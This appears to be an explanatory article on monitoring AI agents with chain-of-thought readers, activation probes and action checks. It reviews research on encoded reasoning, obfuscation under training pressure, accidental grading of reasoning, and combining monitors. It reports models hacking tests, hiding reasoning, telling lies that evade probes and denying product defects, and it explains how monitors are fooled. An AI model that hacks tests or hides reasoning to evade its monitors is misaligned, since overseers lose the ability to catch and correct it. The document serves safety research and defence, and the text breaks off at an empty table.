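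A negative result is more convincing if the test can detect a real effect. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt trained models to use encoded reasoning, which improved the models' answers without letting a reader follow the steps. They found that, under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even their best codes to about 3 bits of information per kilobyte of text.

Three bits are enough to pick one of eight options. At three bits per kilobyte, a paraphrased chain of thought of a thousand words, or roughly six kilobytes, could still carry about 18 bits. That is far too little for a detailed plan, but the decision whether to edit the leap-year test takes only one bit. Paraphrasing can therefore make a long encoded calculation impractical without ruling out a simple hidden signal. Developers can also use paraphrasing as a safeguard, not just a test, by rewording the reasoning at each step before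 the agent reads it again. They then have to accept whatever accuracy the agent loses when a paraphrase drops a useful detail.

Reasoning can become unreadable without a hidden code. Schulz divides encoded reasoning into three forms. In linguistic drift, a model's language gradually moves away from ordinary usage, for example through private abbreviations. In steganography, normal-looking text contains a concealed message. In alien reasoning, the model reasons in ways people can't follow, without concealing anything.

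A paraphrase test suits steganography best, because the visible meaning is clear and another model can easily restate it. The test works less well for the other two forms. A paraphrasing model that doesn't understand a private abbreviation may drop it or guess its meaning. If the agent's action then changes, the developer knows that the passage mattered but not whether anyone could have learned to read it.

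In 2025, Arun Jose found that several ordinary reasoning models produced stretches of reasoning that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave readable answers. When Jose made the models rely only on the legible parts, their accuracy fell by about half, so the illegible passages seemed to help the models reach their answers. But when Jose sampled many answers to the same question, the less legible chains of thought were no more or less likely to be right. The passages might be shorthand, or a harmless leftover from training that had become a normal part of the models' text.

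A fault in the software that runs an open model can also make it produce strings of unrelated words, in both its reasoning and its answers. Before treating garbled text as a code, a developer should run the same model on a different setup and see whether the garbling persists.

### Do probes depend on the wording?

A developer can also use paraphrases to test the monitor instead of the agent. If a CoT monitor's score falls when "hack the test" becomes "adjust the expected value", the monitor was reacting to the wording. The developer can test a probe the same way by running the reworded reasoning through the agent's model and applying the probe to the new activations, with its threshold unchanged.

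One of Haralambiev's experiments came close to testing a paraphrase. A probe missed every case when the "Fanatic" model's own justification was used, but caught every case when that justification was replaced with a handwritten one that had the same meaning. The Fanatic's own text had produced very unusual activations, so other probes may be much less sensitive to wording. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a probe responds to meaning just because it reads activations.

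The comparison should also include honest runs. Rewording might raise the scores of honest and dishonest runs by the same amount. The probe would then rank them as well as before, so its AUROC would not change, but its old threshold would produce many false alarms. Cooney and colleagues saw a threshold fail similarly when they moved a probe from ordinary conversations to trained lies. For the leap-year agent, the developer would want to know whether the probe can still distinguish between an edit made to get a pass and one that corrects a wrong test, when the agents describe both edits in the same words.

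## What happens to each signal when training pushes against the monitor?

Removing or paraphrasing an agent's reasoning is a test of the current model, which further training can change. A developer whose monitor catches an agent editing tests may also want to use the monitor in training, by reducing the reward whenever it raises an alarm. This creates obfuscation pressure, meaning that training rewards the agent for looking harmless to the monitor. The agent may stop editing tests, or it may keep editing them in ways the monitor no longer notices.

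### Two ways to lower a monitor's score

Let *R* be the reward for the task, *M* the monitor's suspicion score and λ the weight the developer gives to that score. Training then tries to increase

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[M]$$

Suppose that *M* is 1 when the monitor raises an alarm and 0 when it doesn't, and that it never flags an honest run. The agent cheats in a share *m* of its runs, the monitor catches a share *d* of the cheating, and each cheat earns *g* more task reward than honest work. Compared with an agent that never cheats, this agent's score differs by

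$$J - J_{\text{honest}} = m\,(g - \lambda d)$$

If λ*d* is larger than *g*, the penalty for cheating exceeds the gain, so the agent's score rises when it cheats less. Its score also rises if it cheats as often as before but the monitor catches less of it (a lower *d*), and the formula doesn't favour either change over the other.

For example, let *g* be 1, λ be 2 and *d* be 0.8. A cheating run is then worth 0.6 less than an honest one, so training discourages cheating. If the agent's reasoning becomes vaguer and *d* drops to 0.3, a cheating run is worth 0.4 more than an honest one, and training encourages it. An agent that always cheats and never gets caught earns the highest possible score.

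Training doesn't always find that solution, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If the monitor catches nearly every cheat from the start, the agent may stop cheating before it produces a cheat that gets through, which leaves almost nothing to push *d* down. If some cheats get through, training strengthens those. A larger penalty increases both the pressure to stop cheating and the pressure to hide it.

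The number of alarms falls in either case, so the developer can't use it to determine which change occurred. To find out, they need separate evidence, such as tests the agent has never seen or a monitor that wasn't used in training.

### Penalising what the agent writes

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first clear demonstration with written reasoning in 2025, in the same work where they found that CoT monitors caught reward hacking better than action-only monitors. They penalised chains of thought that revealed a plan to hack the reward. The model could still hack the reward, but its reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, as Cundy and Gleave (2025) summarise in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

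*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that, after similar training, a small Qwen model wrote code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones in 86% of its attempts at programming problems. A CoT monitor flagged 1.4% of these hacks and 2.9% of the other attempts, so it had become slightly less likely to raise an alarm when the model was cheating. The researchers selected this version of the model because it concealed so much, so the result shows how severe the problem can get rather than how often it occurs.

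Because of results like these, developers try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. OpenAI argued in December 2025 that a model can reason candidly if training never punishes it for what it writes in its chain of thought. Training then favours whatever reasoning best helps the model reach a good answer. Anthropic (2025) said in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought.

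### Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough to protect it. Drori and colleagues (2025) reported that pressure on a model's outputs can spread to its reasoning. Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that the resulting obfuscation can carry over to tasks the model did not see in training.

This has two plausible explanations. First, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the final report, so an agent that learns to leave test edits out of its report may learn to leave them out of its reasoning too. Second, the reasoning comes before the report. If an agent is more likely to admit an edit after reasoning openly about it, penalizing the admission will also make the open reasoning less common.

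A faulty reward can make a model's reasoning uninformative even if nobody penalises the model for looking suspicious. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the model earned a reward only for exceeding it. In another, the model had to score two responses that people had liked equally, one by Google's Gemini and one by Anthropic's Claude, and it earned more for favouring Gemini's. In the third, the instructions were to write correct code, but the model earned a reward only if its code passed some of the tests and failed others.

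By the end of training, these models hacked the reward in 87% of runs on average, compared with 5% for versions trained on the correct rewards. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the hacking runs. In the word-limit task, some outputs were three times too long even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit.

The reward depended only on the output, so the models could earn it even if their reasoning didn't match what they did. A monitor that saw the output could have caught every overlong answer by counting words. The conflict was also more extreme than most real mistakes in reward design. When a set of tests is incomplete, correct code normally still earns the reward, along with some faulty code, but here correct code earned nothing.

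Yan and Hewitt partly repaired the reasoning without knowing what was wrong with the reward. They had a language model compare outputs that had earned different rewards and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained the models with that description in the prompt. The models began to mention the faulty reward in their reasoning, and one wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The developer still has to correct the reward, but is more likely to notice the fault.

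*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can improve the monitorability of a model's reasoning, probably because the model comes to use a narrower, more predictable set of reasoning patterns. The improvement could be smaller when the model was allowed to reason for longer, and it was negligible when the training problems were too hard.

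### Reasoning graded by accident

Developers have also exposed the chain of thought to the reward by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that did this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training.

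Redwood Research suggests that someone could have found the larger error by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of episodes contained the error, a sample of 100 would have included at least one such episode more than 99.9% of the time. For the smaller error, the chance would have been at most about 1%. An automated test could cover far more episodes by changing only the reasoning in each transcript and checking whether the reward changes.

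The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had made the mistake too. It found out after building a system to scan its past training runs. Some of the language models that graded its agents could read the agents' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training runs.

OpenAI concluded that the error probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assessed the evidence for this. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grades, and the models' scores on the tests by Guan and colleagues stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that score. In separate experiments, it deliberately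 graded reasoning and found no change in the properties it measured. All but one of those experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agreed and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the error had caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marked down only those, the penalty would apply to 15 runs in every million across all of training. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while its average monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed such statements.

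Leading developers do so much reinforcement learning that even a fraction as small as fifteen in a million may exceed the total in most published experiments. The review's guess is that training involved ten trillion tokens. If reading the reasoning had changed the grade in 1% of the affected runs, which OpenAI's measurements couldn't rule out, that would have involved up to 1.5 billion tokens.

Training against the monitor would probably damage evidence about a model's goals more than the monitor's ability to catch harmful actions. A model would still tend to write out a complicated plan because it needs the text to work the plan out. Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar distinction in the article on Anthropic, and expects this training mostly to reduce reasoning the model doesn't need to write. One of the first things to disappear could therefore be the leap-year agent's remark that it will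 change the expected value because it can't find the bug.

Greenblatt also suspects the accidents were not the main influence on Anthropic's models. These models don't sharply separate reasoning from output and sometimes reason in the output, so training that grades the output can also shape the reasoning. Developers also train new models partly on text from older ones, which could pass on reasoning that is already less candid. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

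### Training against a probe

Cundy and Gleave tested whether a probe remains more reliable than a text monitor when it influences the reward. They found that training could make a model either honest or evasive, depending on the conditions.

Cundy and Gleave created about 65,000 examples, each with some background information, a question, a truthful reply and a reply that the background contradicts. In one, a finance chief asks whether an app has had any problems, and according to the background it recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples to detect the false replies, then used it to help label the rest. Truthful replies scored 1, lies the probe caught scored −1, and lies it missed scored 2. These scores represent human reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these preferences.

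If the probe catches a share *t* of lies, a model that lies without regard to the probe earns an average of

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

per lie. This is more than the 1 it would earn for the truth only if *t* is below one-third. Yet with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several replies and learns from their rewards, the model lied more than 85% of the time once the probe's recall fell below about 75%. Lying could pay at that level only if the model had learned to favour lies that the probe missed, and its lies did evade the probe with very high probability. The results for three individual models were:

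| Training method | Probe's recall during labelling | Replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of replies instead of its own attempts, so the model can't try different lies and learn which ones the probe misses. With DPO, the rate of lying rose only gradually as the probe became less sensitive, and it stayed below 25% at realistic levels of probe recall.

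The third condition was how far training allowed the model to move from a reference model. GRPO usually includes a penalty for this,

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying down towards zero. With a weak one, about 90% of replies were undetected lies, and the wording became repetitive. The penalty mattered much less when the probe caught about 90% of lies.

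Many of the evasive lies scored below the alarm threshold but still well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms. The probe's scores were therefore still useful after the original threshold had stopped working.

In this experiment, the new model could evade the probe only by changing what it wrote, because the probe always read the *original* model's activations as that model processed the new model's replies. If a developer instead applied the probe to the model being trained, the activations would also change as training altered the weights. A fixed probe might then become less accurate even if the replies stayed the same.

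It is also unclear whether the conditions for honesty would hold in larger models. Cundy and Gleave found that probes become more accurate as models grow, which should help. But larger models may need fewer examples to learn which lies the probe misses, and developers now often train reasoning models with a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a probe this way only if it catches more than 90% of relevant lies, and keeping additional monitors out of training to check for evasion.

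### Checking what the agent did

An action-only monitor has the same weakness as a CoT monitor if it judges actions by how they look. If it penalises a suspicious code comment, the agent can learn to write a different comment and still make the same change to the code.

Checking an action's effect gives the agent less room to do this. Suppose the developer keeps a copy of the leap-year test where the agent can't change it, and runs the agent's function against that copy. Editing the other copy earns the agent no reward, however it describes the edit. To get the reward, it has to make the function return the right number of days.

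But the agent may do this only for the dates in the test, for example by storing the expected answers in the function. The function would still give wrong answers for other dates. The small Qwen model in *Monitorability Is Trainable* often did something similar. It described a general solution in its reasoning, then wrote code that contained the answers to the visible tests. The researchers could count these hacks because they had held back other tests. The leap-year developer could likewise try the function on dates the agent had never seen.

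This works because the developer knows what a correct function should do. Other harmful effects are harder to check. A flaw may cause no trouble until long after the tests end, and a leaked password may leave no trace in the part of the system the developer inspects. Some effects, such as a changed firewall setting, may be legitimate. The check also depends on records that an agent may be able to alter.

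An incomplete check can also create obfuscation pressure. Redwood Research warns in its article on Anthropic that selecting against the reward hacking developers notice may favour forms they are more likely to miss. For example, if developers penalise edits to test files, the agent may learn to change a settings file that controls which tests run.

Monitors can still be useful during training if the developer limits this pressure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a classifier to monitor them. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

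### Rewarding informative reasoning

Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. A developer can reward a model for accurately describing what influenced it, instead of penalising it for admitting the influence. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, tried this with pairs of prompts that differed only by an added hint, fact or incentive. One of their three training methods used reinforcement learning with rewards from language models that judged the reasoning and the answer. The other two taught the model to imitate a copy of itself that had received extra guidance on describing the influence. All three generally improved measured monitorability.

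Part of that improvement may come from the measure. Guan and colleagues estimate recall on hinted answers as *q*/*R*, where *q* is the share of them that the monitor flags and *R* is the smallest share that the hint must have caused. Fu and colleagues prove that this gives only an upper limit. The monitor's true recall on answers that the hint caused, *r*, lies in the range

$$\max\left(0, \frac{q+R-1}{R}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1, \frac{q}{R}\right)$$

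In the earlier example, *q* was 0.3 and *R* was 0.6, which gave a recall of 0.5. The lower limit is 0, because every answer the monitor flagged could have been one the model would have given anyway. On one set of logic questions, training raised a Qwen model's score by 12 points when Fu and colleagues used the upper limit and reduced it by 6 points when they used the lower limit.

These methods also require the developer to choose in advance which influences the model should describe. *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes an objective that needs neither that choice nor a monitor. It uses the conditional mutual information between reasoning and output, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about what the model will do. For each prompt, the model writes *n* chains of thought, each followed by an output. If *pᵢₖ* is the probability of the *i*th output after the *k*th chain of thought,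 the reward for the *i*th pair is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar{p}_i}, \qquad \bar{p}_i = \frac{p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in}}{n}$$

where *Lᵢ* is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other chains of thought for the same prompt.

Suppose the leap-year agent writes two chains of thought, the first ending in an edited test and the second in a repaired function. If the edit has a probability of 0.9 after the first chain and 0.1 after the second, the average is 0.5 and the logarithm is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If both chains are so vague that the edit has a probability of 0.5 after either, the logarithm is log(0.5/0.5), or 0. The agent therefore gets a higher reward for reasoning that makes clear which action will follow.

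A model could increase this reward by inventing a code, for example by mentioning the weather whenever it was about to edit a test. The method discourages this by penalising the model if the outputs that follow a given chain of thought differ too much from those the original model would have produced. It also concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, so the model can't do well just by improving reasoning that was already clear.

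Monitorability can improve in two ways under this objective. In *revelation*, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning now shows what it is doing. In *replacement*, the model reasons differently, which leads it to behave differently. The objective doesn't favour either one, so it may reduce misconduct without misconduct labels.

The researchers tested the method on three models with degraded reasoning, including gpt-oss-120b after training to reason in fewer tokens. On graduate-level science questions, the method recovered 56% of the monitorability lost in this training while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

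The second was the small Qwen model that had learned to evade a CoT monitor. The third was a version of gpt-oss-120b that Haskins and colleagues (2026) had designed as a customer-support agent that hides product defects. It had learned to disguise its reasoning from documents about monitoring, without any penalty on the reasoning itself. The results for these two models were:

| Measure | Before | After |
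|---|---|---|
| Qwen model: attempts that hacked the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen model: hacks the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen model: other attempts the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Support agent: denials of a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support agent: denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Undetected hacks fell from about 85% of the Qwen model's attempts to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model more often writing reasoning that led to correct code instead of a hack. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining hacks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, since the monitor caught only 3.9% of hacks by a version that was rewarded for length and wrote about as much.

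Removing the penalty for changing what follows a given chain of thought had mixed effects. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of the Qwen model's hacks but also flagged 20.1% of its other attempts, and the model produced correct code less often. The support agent completely stopped denying defects.

Fu and colleagues object that this kind of objective can reward information unrelated to what the monitor is meant to detect. For example, the leap-year agent could earn the full reward by writing clearly that it will change the expected value, without revealing why.

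The method has not yet been extended to agents that take many steps, because generating and scoring alternative continuations for them takes a lot of compute. It is also unknown how much of the gains would remain after further training or under attempts at evasion, especially as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

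## How should monitors of text, actions and internal states be combined?

A second monitor helps only where it catches something the first one misses. If a probe flags only the test edits that a CoT monitor already flags, it adds nothing, however accurate it is on its own. A weaker probe that flags different edits could add a lot. A developer choosing monitors for the coding agent needs to know how much the monitors' mistakes overlap, which separate recall figures don't show.

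### The arithmetic of two monitors

Suppose the agent completes 10,000 episodes and misbehaves in 100 of them. A text monitor catches 80% of the bad episodes and a probe catches 70%. Each also raises 99 false alarms, or 1% of the 9,900 harmless episodes. If the monitors make their mistakes independently, the probe catches 70% of the 20 bad episodes that the text monitor misses, or 14. If they tend to miss the same episodes, the probe might catch only 4 of those 20.

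| Which monitor raises an alarm | Bad episodes, independent mistakes | Bad episodes, overlapping mistakes | Harmless episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 66 | 1 |
| Text monitor only | 24 | 14 | 98 |
| Probe only | 14 | 4 | 98 |
| Neither | 6 | 16 | 9,703 |

If the two monitors make independent mistakes, a developer who acts when either one fires catches 94 bad episodes and gets about 197 false alarms. Acting only when both fire catches 56, with about one false alarm. If their mistakes overlap, acting when either fires catches 84. The probe then adds 4 catches and 98 false alarms.

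If *r* is the text monitor's recall and *q* is the share of its misses that the probe catches, the recall of the "either" rule is

$$r + (1-r)\,q$$

so the probe's overall recall matters only through *q*. Unfortunately, *q* is hard to measure, because a good text monitor leaves few misses to test the probe on. With 20 misses and a true *q* of 0.2, the estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

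False alarms can also overlap, for example when an honest agent working on a security project triggers both monitors with the same language. If 50 of each monitor's 99 false alarms came from the same episodes, the "either" rule would produce 148 false alarms and the "both" rule 50, so requiring agreement would no longer remove nearly all false alarms.

The pair caught 94 bad episodes and the text monitor caught 80, but the pair also raised twice as many false alarms. A fair comparison is with a single monitor that raises as many as the pair. If the text monitor catches 86 bad episodes when the developer loosens its threshold to 2% false positives, it beats the pair with overlapping mistakes but not the pair with independent ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) makes the general point that recall from an "either" rule means little without its false-positive rate, and it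 reports its own auditor's 30% recall only alongside a 16% false-positive rate.

A developer can't always offset the false positives from another monitor by tightening a detector's threshold. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a Qwen model caught 73.2% of malicious agent sessions at a 7.3% false-positive rate. But it gave many sessions identical scores, so no threshold could separate them, and it caught only 0.7% of malicious sessions when the false-positive rate was limited to either 1% or 5%.

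Adding the monitors' scores together often makes better use of them than an "either" or "both" rule. When the mistakes are independent, each monitor's result *s* multiplies the odds that an episode is bad:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid s_1,s_2)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid s_1,s_2)} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(s_1\mid\text{bad})}{P(s_1\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(s_2\mid\text{bad})}{P(s_2\mid\text{harmless})}$$

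The odds that an episode is bad start at 1 to 99. An alarm from the text monitor multiplies them by 0.80/0.01 = 80, and no alarm from the probe multiplies them by 0.30/0.99, or about 0.3. The resulting odds are about 0.24, or a 20% chance that the episode is bad. This matches the table, where 24 of the 122 episodes that only the text monitor flags are bad. The chance is 12.5% when only the probe raises an alarm and 98% when both monitors do, so reviewers with limited time should start with the episodes that both flag.

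Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is why developers often combine monitors with a weighted sum of their scores. If the monitors' mistakes overlap, a plain sum counts the shared evidence twice, so developers have to fit the weights to labelled examples.

### Do different monitors make different mistakes?

A set of text monitors is the easiest combination to build. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) describes an experiment in which Koran and colleagues made twelve monitors from one small model by varying the prompts and fine-tuning. They combined dissimilar monitors in groups of five, and 94.6% of these groups outperformed a single call to a larger model at about the same cost.

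Jha found that disagreement between monitors is a poor guide to which ones to combine. He used 24 open models from nine families to score backdoored programs. Across the 276 possible pairs, how much two monitors agreed about the backdoored programs had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much the pair improved on its better member. Competent monitors agree partly because they both find the real backdoors, while weak ones disagree largely because they make different mistakes. Averaging the weak monitors' scores doesn't make them good at finding backdoors.

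Combining models from different families worked no better than combining equally skilled models from the same family. The benefit of combining also shrank as the monitors improved, and no method of choosing a group by the correlations between its monitors beat using the best monitor alone. All the monitors read the same short programs, so the study doesn't show what happens when a second monitor reads a different kind of evidence, or when the agent works for hours.

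Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) did test a different kind of evidence, combining a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations with a text classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The task was to detect users trying to get dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information from Claude. The researchers set every system to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, 0.1%, so the comparison is fair in the sense above.

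The probe and the classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining two text classifiers helped much less. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Jha's results are a reason not to rely on that correlation alone, but here the researchers measured the improvement directly. They chose the weights using the test data, which makes the combination look better than it is, though probably not by much because equal weights worked almost as well.

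This is good evidence that a probe can add to a text monitor, but weaker evidence about an agent's intentions, because dangerous information is visible in the conversation and a concealed plan may not be. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes outperformed action-only monitors on sabotage, but they conclude that more research is needed on how to fit probes into a developer's monitoring.

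A combined monitor could also use output probabilities. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied models that state false facts. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, confidence in the output detected errors about as well as a probe, or better. The paper recommends combining the two because they are partly independent, but it did not test the combination.

A developer could also combine several probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a single general-purpose deception probe improved AUROC by only 0.032. Picking the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but the researchers made those choices with hindsight. A developer monitoring a live agent wouldn't know which type to expect, so they would have to run all the probes, and the false alarms would add up. If five probes each flagged 1% of harmless episodes independently, together they would flag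 4.9%.

### A cheap probe before a costly reader

A linear probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the agent has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion operations to read the same token, roughly 20,000 times as many. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the cost of text monitors is one reason developers had not been running them on the agents involved in recent incidents.

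This difference in cost favours a cascade, in which a cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to an expensive one. If the cheap monitor costs *c*₁ per episode, the expensive one costs *c*₂ and the cheap one passes on a share *e*, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Anthropic's first cascade screened conversations with a text classifier that cost about a third as much as the main classifier and passed about 10% of conversations on to it. If the main classifier's cost is 1, the cascade cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, most of which came from the first classifier. Anthropic then replaced the first classifier with a probe that added almost no cost and passed on about 5.5% of conversations. This cut the total to roughly 0.055, about an eighth of what it had been.

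In this version, when the probe passes a conversation on to the text classifier, the final score is a weighted sum of their two scores, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the new system and found one serious vulnerability, the lowest rate of any system in the study.

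*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also recommends probes as the first stage of a cascade. Its probes recognised conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user, with an average AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike their training examples. Their performance was comparable to that of medium-sized language models on the same task.

A cascade is a form of the "both" rule, because the text monitor reads only the episodes that the probe flags. Suppose the developer loosens the probe's threshold so that it flags 90 of the 100 bad episodes and 5% of the harmless ones. The text monitor then reads 585 episodes instead of 10,000. If it keeps its old threshold and its mistakes are independent of the probe's, it catches 72 bad episodes and raises about 5 false alarms.

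That leaves room to lower the text monitor's threshold for flagging as well. If it caught 92% of the bad episodes it read while flagging 10% of the harmless ones, the cascade would catch 83 bad episodes with about 50 false alarms. The cascade would then catch more bad episodes and raise fewer false alarms than the original text monitor, while its text monitor read only 6% as much. Whether a real monitor could do this depends on how its scores are distributed and on whether the harmless episodes that the probe flags are also unusually hard for the text monitor to judge.

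No reader can catch the 10 bad episodes that the probe never passed on. Checking a random sample of the rest would find them slowly, since 500 of the remaining 9,415 episodes would contain about 0.5 bad ones on average. Running the probe on known cases of misconduct is more informative, if those cases resemble what the agent would actually do.

The same reasoning applies to the action distribution. Rerunning a step 100 times takes far too much compute to do for every step, but it may be worth doing for the few that a probe and a reader both flag as suspicious.

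### Giving a monitor more to read

For an ideal monitor, extra information can never hurt. Anwar and colleagues extend their analysis of the chain of thought to a monitor that also sees the activations. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z*ₜ the written reasoning, *Z*ₗ the activations and *Y* the property the monitor is looking for. The most that an ideal monitor could gain from the activations depends on

$$I(Y;Z_L \mid X, Z_T)$$

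which is the information they hold about the property beyond what the prompt and the text already reveal. In practice a probe can help even when this quantity is small. A model computes its activations from the text, so a reader with perfect knowledge of the model could in principle work them out. No text monitor can do that, and a probe makes it unnecessary.

Real monitors sometimes do worse when they see more. Researchers tested this on three sets of sabotage tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent. In seven of eight combinations of monitor and task set, the monitor did better with part of the agent's reasoning and actions than with all of them. But monitors that saw only actions did worst in five of the eight combinations and never did best.

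The transcripts suggested that this happened because agents often discussed the harmful side task so openly that the monitor concluded the user must have asked for it, even though it could also see the user's actual request. A monitor for the coding agent might similarly read several pages about why the leap-year test had to change and accept the agent's view.

Dividing the work between two models reduced this problem. One read the whole record and picked out suspicious excerpts. The other, the judge, saw only the assigned task and those excerpts, and gave the score. On short coding problems, this raised the catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method. Using a stronger model as the judge increased the gain to 31.5 points, at a modest extra cost because the judge had little to read.

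The method did worse on SHADE-Arena, where the model choosing excerpts often classified the side task as harmless and left out the most incriminating passages. Weaker monitors benefited most from reading only excerpts, so the best current models may benefit less. On the other hand, the transcripts were at most about 40,000 tokens long, and today's agents can produce far longer ones.

Scoring each kind of evidence separately can also keep one from influencing the assessment of the other. *CoT Red-Handed* (Arnav, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, 2025) found that a weighted average of separate scores for reasoning and actions outperformed monitors of either one alone.

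Extra text can also help or hurt a probe. When Hollinsworth and colleagues left the agent's earlier reasoning in the transcript, the AUROC of every probe on the smallest Nemotron model fell by 0.13 to 0.17 on SHADE-Arena. On another test, where a hint had led the model to change its answer, keeping the reasoning improved every probe they tried it with.

### Passing internal readings to a reader

Besides selecting which episodes the text monitor reads, a probe can mark the sentences in the coding agent's report that look most like lies, so that the text monitor can focus on them. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), Avi Parrack and colleagues tested this kind of help by giving a text monitor a probe's score for each token. They found a weak but encouraging improvement over a text monitor without the scores.

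This design can count the same evidence twice. If a high probe score sends an episode to the text monitor, and the text monitor then uses that score as new evidence, it will be overconfident. The developer could instead show the text monitor only which sentences scored above or below the episode's average. The text monitor might also rely too much on the probe and analyze the text less carefully.

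In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave internal readings to an AI agent with a harder job, identifying a model's hidden behaviour. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 talked to each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers compared how often the agent succeeded with different tools.

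Internal access had mixed results in this study, although Hollinsworth and colleagues cite it as a case in which such access gave no uplift. Five internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from example conversations, and fell by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

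The best tools used only text and had another model generate many varied prompts. The most successful one raised the overall rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. In one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two text tools.

Useful evidence often failed to help because the investigating agent didn't use it well. The agent sometimes ignored a tool, followed a false lead or couldn't turn a clue into the right guess. One model under investigation secretly wrote test answers into its code, much as the leap-year agent might. An internal tool returned features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigating agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A monitor has an easier task because its target, dishonest test edits,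 is specified in advance. Still, a developer should measure how much a probe improves the reader's decisions, since a good AUROC for the probe alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

### When the signals disagree

If one monitor raises an alarm and another does not, a weighted sum of their scores gives a middling result. This discards information, because which monitors raised the alarm can suggest what happened. For example, the developer of the coding agent might have a CoT monitor, an action-only monitor and a probe that estimates whether the agent represents "I did nothing the user did not ask for" as false.

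| Reasoning | Actions | Probe | What may have happened | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
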